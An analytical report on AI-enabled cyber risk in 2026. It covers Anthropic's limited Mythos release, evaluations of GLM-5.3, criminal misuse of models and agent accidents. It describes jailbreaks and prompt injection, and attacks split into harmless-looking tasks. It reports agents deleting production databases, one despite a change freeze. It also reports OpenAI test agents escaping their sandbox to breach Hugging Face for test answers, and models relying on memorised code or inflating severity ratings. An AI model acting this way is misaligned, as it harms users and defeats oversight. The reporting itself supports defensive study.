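The clearest test so far of one developer's restraint began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of selling it. Without human help, the model could find a flaw in a program and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of serious flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

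Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and it designed the limited release, Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

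### How long the head start lasted

The head start would end once attackers could download a similar model and run it themselves. Two Chinese releases are candidates for that moment.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 18 weeks |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 20 weeks |
| Early November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 30 weeks |

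Anthropic's own researchers chose the earlier one, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". On that view, the head start lasted a little under five months. It lasted seven months if only K3.1 Pro was good enough. Many partners had several weeks more because they were using Mythos Preview before it was announced. The organisations that joined in June had at most about 12 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out, slightly less than the 90 days that people who find a flaw usually wait before making it public.

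Anthropic's decision does not explain the whole interval, because other closed models were catching up much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April as well. By late June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 was beating Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. By then, Anthropic had also begun selling Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with safeguards.

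If Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview through its ordinary service in April, Z.ai would probably still have published GLM-5.3 about when it did. But attackers would have had roughly two extra months to try to get past Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a model.

### What defenders found and fixed

More than 10,000 serious flaws had been found by 22 May, including 400 of the 2,000 bugs in the most important systems of Cloudflare, an internet company. In one release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

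It's much harder to find out how many of these flaws anyone fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the work on open-source software, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the open-source work. In May, Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard's first figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

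| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled because Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over that period and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if nobody reported another flaw.

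The real position is probably somewhat better, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and some reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers, with a warning that they might contain false alarms. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Claude also tends to overstate how serious a flaw is. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

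VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, gives a much lower number of fixes, 217 out of 37,966 findings. The trade press repeated this figure, for example in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). It understates the rate of repair, because Anthropic had passed on fewer than one in seven of those findings to maintainers. The 217 also comes from Anthropic's detailed ledger, which lists far fewer fixes than the dashboard total of 629. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch around the start of September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, and suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the ledger enough.

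The figure of 421 helps in judging the head start because it dates from about when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only a few hundred of the open-source flaws when attackers got a capable open model.

The main obstacle to fixing flaws is a shortage of people. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In the first three weeks after a separate Anthropic product launched, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which is on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

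That last figure makes it unclear how much defenders needed Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks for trust without releasing details. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting flaws. AISI's tests support at least the claim about exploitation. If Schneier is right about finding flaws, defenders outside the programme could have done much of the same work with public models. The main benefit of withholding Mythos Preview would then be keeping its exploit-writing ability from attackers.

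### How capable GLM-5.3 is

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic also reported that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

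Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so results from other evaluators are important. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems.

Japan's AI safety institute gave the most detailed account of its methods. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A grading program runs the code that the model submits and awards up to 16 points for what the code achieves. The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

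| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 |

Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost about $679, or roughly $17 each. CAISI gave the model a higher score because it counted the best of three tries instead of a single one. That score was about 9.8, or 61% of the maximum. NIST had given Kimi K3, another leading open model, 32% on the same benchmark.

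The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, well below its predecessor. The testers found in the logs that the model had submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings in the software that passed information to the model, every task received a grade. A low score can therefore reflect the testing set-up instead of the model.

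The score may also overstate the danger. The institute tested the engine without the other protections in a real browser. GLM-5.3 may also have seen the flaws or their fixes in its training data. The security firm Irregular found evidence of this problem in a different test, where models had to find flaws planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that code GLM-5.3 remembered contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined.

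Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several interdependent stages. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the tasks, which supports Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak.

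On this evidence, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing individual exploits but was much weaker than the newest closed models at long attacks. Whether it had fully caught up with Mythos Preview depends on which estimate of the lag is used. CAISI's estimate suggests a lag of four months, which would put GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag, which would put it level with models from before Mythos Preview.

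### The Firefox experiment

A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is before users have installed it. Software companies call the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users the patch gap. Most attackers used to gain little from this gap because exploiting it took a lot of time and skill.

Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 had changed this (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They gave the model only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, just visiting a malicious page could have let an attacker read files on the visitor's computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

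Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The larger sum would deter many small criminals. It matters less to a group that plans to attack every new version, because the group can reuse most of the preparation.

The researchers presented the work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting GLM-5.3 blocked them. They spent a similar sum trying to compromise Google's Chrome with the model and failed, though better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded.

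The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on an unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

The experiment shows a limit of Project Glasswing. Mozilla was one of the defenders that made the best use of Mythos Preview, but an open model could still break into its browser months later. A head start lets defenders remove existing flaws, but they have to keep finding and fixing new ones after it ends. Each fix opens another patch gap, so speed matters more than before. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That would push maintainers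 to fix flaws faster, although many already have more reports than they can handle.

### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

In autumn 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the danger had been exaggerated. If Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but thought existing trends would speed up rather than jump suddenly. His main evidence was GLM-5.3. In his view it had reached the same threshold of ability, anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed.

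A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called Black October. It included one known as PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a service for managing code. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not catastrophe. So far, he had seen technology companies work much harder to keep their products secure, while public infrastructure kept running.

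The October disclosures don't settle the argument, because defenders with better tools would report a wave of flaws even if attackers did nothing.

Lambert's reasoning has a gap, because he uses GLM-5.3, a model released in August, to judge what would have happened in April. By August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview to repair software flaws for almost five months. An attacker with the same ability in April would have found all those flaws still open. Supporters of the limited release can therefore argue that little harm followed GLM-5.3 because the head start had worked.

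But the figures for open-source software make it hard to give the head start all the credit. With only 421 known patches at the start of September, most of the protection would have to come from repairs that companies made privately. There are other possible explanations:

- GLM-5.3 may have been too weak at long attacks to do what people had feared from Mythos.
- An exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a criminal would also have to get people to visit the malicious page.
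- Criminals may need more than a few months to adopt a new tool, in which case the harm is still to come.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, and that a model criminals can run privately could help them with many tasks. If he is right, keeping the ability to write exploits scarce protects people less than Anthropic assumes in its policy.

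An experiment could help decide between these accounts. Testers could take the April and late-August versions of the same widely used programs, give an open model the same budget for attacking each, and count its successes. If the model succeeded often against the April versions but rarely against the August ones, the repairs would have made the programs much harder to attack. If it succeeded about equally often against both, something other than the repairs would have kept harm low, which would favour Lambert's account. If it failed against both, it would be too weak to show what an open Mythos could have done, and the testers should repeat the experiment with K3.1 Pro.

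Records of real attacks could also help show whether the head start worked. If it did, software that Glasswing partners had checked should have suffered fewer successful attacks after August than similar unchecked software. Some early evidence comes from VulnCheck, which knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That fits both accounts, because attackers may have found the other flaws already fixed or may never have been interested in them.

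The release of K3.1 Pro's weights is another test of Lambert's position. The model is stronger than GLM-5.3, and its weights were released when more than 4,000 flaws reported to maintainers had no known patch. If serious harm remains rare for a year after the release, Lambert's position will look much more plausible.

People who disagree about holding back Mythos Preview in April may still agree about what to do next. Lawfare, a site on law and security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. Open models came close to Mythos Preview within months, which suggests Lawfare is right about the battle in the long run. But securing systems takes time, and delaying a model's release can provide some.

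### Whether restraint is contagious

Z.ai also showed some restraint. When it announced GLM-5.3, it said it was holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first. Z.ai had also used the model defensively, finding 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

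This looks like Project Glasswing on a smaller scale, and other developers have taken similar steps. OpenAI gives defenders early access to its models through a programme called Daybreak, and Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro's training data. Anthropic's example may have made it normal to give defenders access first, but the evidence that other developers imitated it is mostly timing. Z.ai may have wanted to avoid blame for attacks, or to advertise how capable its model was. It had also trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

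The restraint that spread was much weaker. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable cybersecurity models. Z.ai's two-week limits lengthened the head start by about a tenth. According to Anthropic, maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch one serious flaw, which leaves no time for users to install the update. The extra work on safeguards also seems to have achieved little, since Fasano and colleagues easily got past them a month later.

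Anthropic has relaxed its own limits too. On 6 October it opened a programme with three levels of access that lets qualified security professionals use its most capable models with fewer blocks. This is a sensible response to GLM-5.3, because withholding a strong model from defenders protects fewer people once attackers can download a similar one. But other developers can use the same reasoning to justify publishing their weights.

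## What criminal groups have done with capable models

Most of what the public knows about criminal use of AI comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they show what determined offenders can do with a model, but not how often they do it. The offenders used Anthropic's generally available Claude models: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

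### Extortion and fraud

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, committed several of the worst thefts. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that developers had accidentally left there. Once inside a company's systems, the thieves often gave Claude only a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it work out how the network was arranged. In one case they went from a single stolen key to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

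AI agents did nearly all of the work in these attacks. The thieves took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

In a separate case, a Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. The same criminal then targeted AI companies, hiding instructions in material that one vendor's automated testing system would read. The system followed them and revealed the vendor's keys to several AI services. The criminal tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days. The goal was to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but the criminal never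 did.

A Chinese studio carried out the largest fraud in Anthropic's account without any hacking. It ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although Claude operated about three-quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of the fake profiles chatted with at least 25,000 real people, who had to buy coins to keep talking. The studio hired workers for video calls and used other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Claude almost never refused, because each conversation looked like ordinary role play. Anthropic gives no figure for the victims' losses.

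Other developers have found similar crimes. In September 2026, Google disclosed that an intruder in a cloud network had used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours (cited by the Korean lawyer 이 in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, 2026).

None of the hacking in Anthropic's cases depended on an entirely new technique. AI mainly made the work cheaper, which changes who is worth attacking. An attack pays if

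p × G > c

where p is the chance of success, G is the gain from a success and c is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a small firm's data would bring in $20,000 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. The expected gain is $200. A skilled hacker wouldn't spend two days on that, but an AI agent that costs $20 per attempt makes it profitable. Anthropic likewise expects cheaper attacks to bring in targets that were previously not worth the trouble.

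### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) summarises the account the exchange published five days later.

| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| June | Got a developer on Binance's wallet team to download a tool they had tampered with |
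| September | Gave a second engineer a fake job interview, after which the engineer downloaded malicious code |
| 20 October | Used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems |
| 29 October | Ran a script from one of those systems and withdrew cryptocurrency for nearly four hours |

People disagree about how much AI mattered. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but thinks its speed suggests that the hackers at least used AI to improve their methods. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also said in a talk at the Oxford Union that AI helps attackers, according to Ingham (2026) in *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*.

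Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes the opposite view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Segal considers every step conventional except the use of Binance's own AI tool, and says "none of it required a model". The money laundering fits this view. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the thieves made about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets, moving funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. A co-founder of Elliptic, which traces such payments, thinks this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent.

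The public evidence favors Segal's argument. Speed is weak evidence of AI use, because a simple script can also move money in seconds. The only documented use of AI is the internal tool, and it's unclear whether the hackers could have reached the two developers' systems without it. If they needed the tool, the safeguards of whichever company made the underlying model would probably have done little to stop them, because the requests came from a real employee's computer.

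The case also shows how crime and state action overlap. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking operation, though North Korea denies involvement. Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that American agencies regard stolen cryptocurrency as a major source of funding for the country's weapons programmes. But the state seems to rely on ordinary criminals to launder the money. A researcher who follows the group told Greig that it quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. Threats of arrest do little to deter hackers whose own government employs them, and a government can also afford more computing power than most gangs.

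### What a provider can detect

A company that runs a closed model can watch how customers use it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known example. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

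The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

The group broke into a few of its targets before the volume and persistence of its activity led to its detection, which limited the harm. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned affected organisations.

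Banned users can also come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and set the platform to use more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse.

Stolen access keys make detection harder still, because the attacker's requests are mixed in with a paying customer's. One French-speaking hacktivist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. Working alone with Claude, the hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and published a searchable database of people linked to a political movement.

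### Why misuse of open models is hard to see

When a criminal runs a downloaded model on a private machine, no provider sees the requests, and there is no account to ban. Known cases therefore underrepresent criminal use of open-weight models. Suppose 100 gangs use closed models and 100 use open-weight ones. If developers detect 30% of the first group and investigators discover 2% of the second, the public will hear about 30 gangs using closed models and two using open ones. Closed models will look fifteen times as popular, even though equal numbers of gangs use each kind.

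The scarcity of documented extortion cases involving open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that criminals avoid them. Misuse is easier to document when the model's output is itself the evidence, which may be why investigators know so much about the use of modified open image generators to make child sexual abuse material. A stolen database does not show which model was used in the theft.

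Developers sometimes see only part of an operation that uses both closed and open models. Anthropic found a consultant using Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the software but didn't affect the system itself. A criminal group could do the same, using a closed model to write its tools and an open one to run them. Roberts also mentions unconfirmed reports that criminal syndicates are training their own models on data about hacks like the one on Binance.

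Laboratory tests can show whether open models are good enough for crime, but not whether criminals use them. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes tests by the security company XBOW in August. Cheaper models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, could mostly complete moderately complex hacking tasks that such models had failed six months earlier. They can also make up for lower skill by trying more often. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success. If each attempt is a tenth of the price of one with an expensive model, all ten would cost no more than a single attempt with the expensive model.

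Once the stronger GLM-5.3 came out later that month, criminals had a practical alternative to closed models for at least some hacking. The number who have switched is unknown, and developers' threat reports are a poor way to estimate it.

### The obstacles that remain

AI has lowered the skill barrier more than any other. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes invented results or reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. By 2026, Anthropic was finding individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

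A criminal also needs a way into the target. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions started with stolen login details, and the Binance hackers spent more than four months deceiving employees and moving between computers. AI can help by searching for exposed keys or making convincing fake identities, but it can't guarantee that employees will believe them.

Criminals with better models still need a victim who will pay for stolen data or someone willing to exchange stolen cryptocurrency. Binance estimated that about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, was frozen after the October theft, partly because rival companies acted quickly. The thieves were left with a huge sum, but a smaller group without experienced launderers might have kept much less.

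Biological attacks present a different obstacle because a criminal has to obtain materials and make them work in a laboratory. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain a biological weapon and use it. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025) accepts that materials may prove a bigger bottleneck than knowledge and that few people want to cause such harm, but he finds neither point very reassuring. Screening DNA orders is one way to keep materials scarce.

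Trials with novices suggest that models help more with planning than with practical work. In one of Anthropic's trials of Opus 4, plans for acquiring a weapon scored about 2.5 times as high when people had the model as when they had only the internet. The nonprofit Active Site ran a more realistic trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting harmless laboratory tasks similar to steps in producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

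The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. It is good evidence that those older models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't show what current models would do.

### Which uses restraint has delayed

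Company restraint has probably delayed criminals' use of the strongest models for writing exploits. None of Anthropic's hacking cases involved Fable or Mythos, which is consistent with a delay, although Fable was on sale for only the last part of the period and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. For individual exploits, most of that delay was over by late August, when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

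Safeguards have also limited help with dangerous biology. Anthropic found a researcher, in a country where it doesn't offer its services, planning work to adapt bird flu to mammals. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, the company's filters kept the researcher on its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher, a working scientist, meant harm, but the same filters would hinder a terrorist. The filters work less well when research has an obvious medical use. Another scientist got Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, because the project aimed to weaken a virus.

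One company's safeguards can also lead people, including criminals, to choose a less careful competitor. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to distill Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of Anthropic's safeguards. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

Restraint with frontier models hardly affects the most common crimes. Dating scammers need a model that can converse fluently, and data thieves need one that can search code and sort files. Ordinary models can already do this, and they have too many legitimate uses for developers to withdraw them. Providers can still ban the offenders they detect, which makes crime harder, but they can't cut off anyone who has downloaded a good enough model.

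## How careless businesses cause harm without meaning to

In April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records an outage of 30 hours. Nobody had attacked the company or asked the agent to delete anything, so safeguards that look for malicious users had nothing to detect.

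The cloud company Railway hosted the database. Its account of the accident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's computer. The token had the broadest permissions Railway offers. Railway gave anyone who deleted data through its website 48 hours to undo it, but not programs that sent the command directly, as the agent did. Railway recovered all the data and within days extended the 48-hour delay to programs.

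### The four links

Misconfiguration usually does its worst damage through a chain of four conditions:

- The model is capable enough to carry out long tasks by itself.
- It has broad permissions.
- It reads text from strangers, or strangers can reach it over the internet.
- Nobody is watching closely enough to stop it.

Text from strangers is dangerous because a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form. Someone can hide a command in an email or web page, and an agent that reads it may follow the command. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker who takes over an agent also gains its permissions, which is why the hijacked internal tool was useful in the Binance theft.

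In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned about agents that combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* summarises the warning. Such an agent can leak secrets to anyone who gets instructions into the content it reads. Removing any one of the three prevents this, because the attacker needs secrets to steal, a way to instruct the agent and a way to get the secrets out.

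Accidents can also happen when fewer things go wrong. PocketOS's agent deleted data without any hostile text prompting it, because it had a powerful token and a command that took effect at once. The deletion would have failed if the token had been limited to a test project. A supervisor would probably have been too slow to stop it.

A firm can estimate its worst case for harm that builds up gradually:

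greatest loss = damage possible per hour × hours until someone stops it

If an AI agent can pay out at most $200 an hour and someone checks the account once a day, the firm can lose up to $4,800 before anyone notices. Hourly checks reduce that to $200. When an agent deletes data, the damage happens all at once and frequent checks don't limit it, so the firm has to rely on narrow permissions, delays and separate backups.

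Telling an agent to be careful is much weaker protection than limiting what it can do. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. The user had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent could still make them.

### Servers and agents open to the internet

Many firms and hobbyists run open-weight models with a free program called Ollama. By default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. About 23,000 of them were persistently online and accounted for most of the activity. Nearly half of the hosts could use tools, for example to run code or operate other programs.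 Strangers could use the exposed machines for spam or fraud while the owners paid for the electricity.

These counts depend heavily on the method. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack) reports over 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026, up from 1,139 in the same search the previous September, but some of the rise came from the search engine getting better at recognising them. A reachable server may also require a password. Marr checked for this when scanning about a million AI services for the security company Intruder (*From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*).

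| Software | Use | Reachable | Open without a login | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models | 5,200+ | 1,652 | 31% |
| Langflow | Building agents | 300+ | 25 | 8% |
| Flowise | Building agents | 2,650+ | 92 | 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models | 12,000+ | 24 | 0.2% |

Flowise servers are less often left open than Ollama servers, but an open one can be more serious because it may hold working connections to a firm's other systems. Marr found one that displayed a list of stored credentials. It hid the passwords, but an intruder might still have been able to use the connected tools.

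Personal agents increase the risk further. OpenClaw, a popular agent installed on people's own machines, originally accepted connections from any network by default. In February 2026 the company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 copies reachable from the internet, according to Techzine, and anyone who got into one could use everything the agent could. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, reports that a security researcher had already used exposed control panels to read credentials for connected applications and take control of the environment the agent ran in.

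The number of exposed copies of OpenClaw then fell sharply. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) credits public warnings and changes by operators, though Censys, using a different method, still counted 63,070 live copies on 31 March. Meanwhile, the total number of exposed AI systems rose from about 164,000 to nearly 268,000 in nine months, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (ClawBeat, 2026), which summarizes an Axios report on Censys data. An earlier preview by Censys (2026) gave higher totals but almost the same growth, a little over 60%. Of nearly 114,000 exposed copies of n8n, a tool for automating office work, about 77,000 were running versions with critical flaws.

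Firms can also leak data without running a server. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that 35,578 apps built with the AI model Grok could be opened without signing in, and that some exposed internal data from X, SpaceXSI and 30 other organisations. Corvin's *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (2026) describes how coding agents posted more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 technology firms to public code repositories. Some of the screenshots showed customer records.

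These figures show that the conditions for an accident or a theft are common, and that a careless setup can last for months without visible consequence. They don't measure how often somebody exploited such a setup.

### Failures at careful organisations

Within two weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI disclosed that models being tested had acted against real organisations. In each case, the testers were measuring how well the models could hack and had deliberately switched off some safeguards.

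OpenAI ran its agents in isolated virtual computers. They could install software through a shared package server, which had a limited internet connection, and many of them used the same login. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents began leaving one another notes on this server in May, then used flaws in it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled security incidents did not understand its significance. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff let the test continue.

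The server failed in early July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and within about a day the agents found another way out. Between 10 and 13 July they combined previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems with login details that its users had accidentally published. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents were looking for answers to their test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models.

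The agents broke through barriers, so this was more than a misconfiguration. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that training had sometimes rewarded agents for similar tricks. But ordinary mistakes, including the shared login and the missed warnings, made the intrusion easier. The test also gave agents little reason to stop. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes during the incident were among these.

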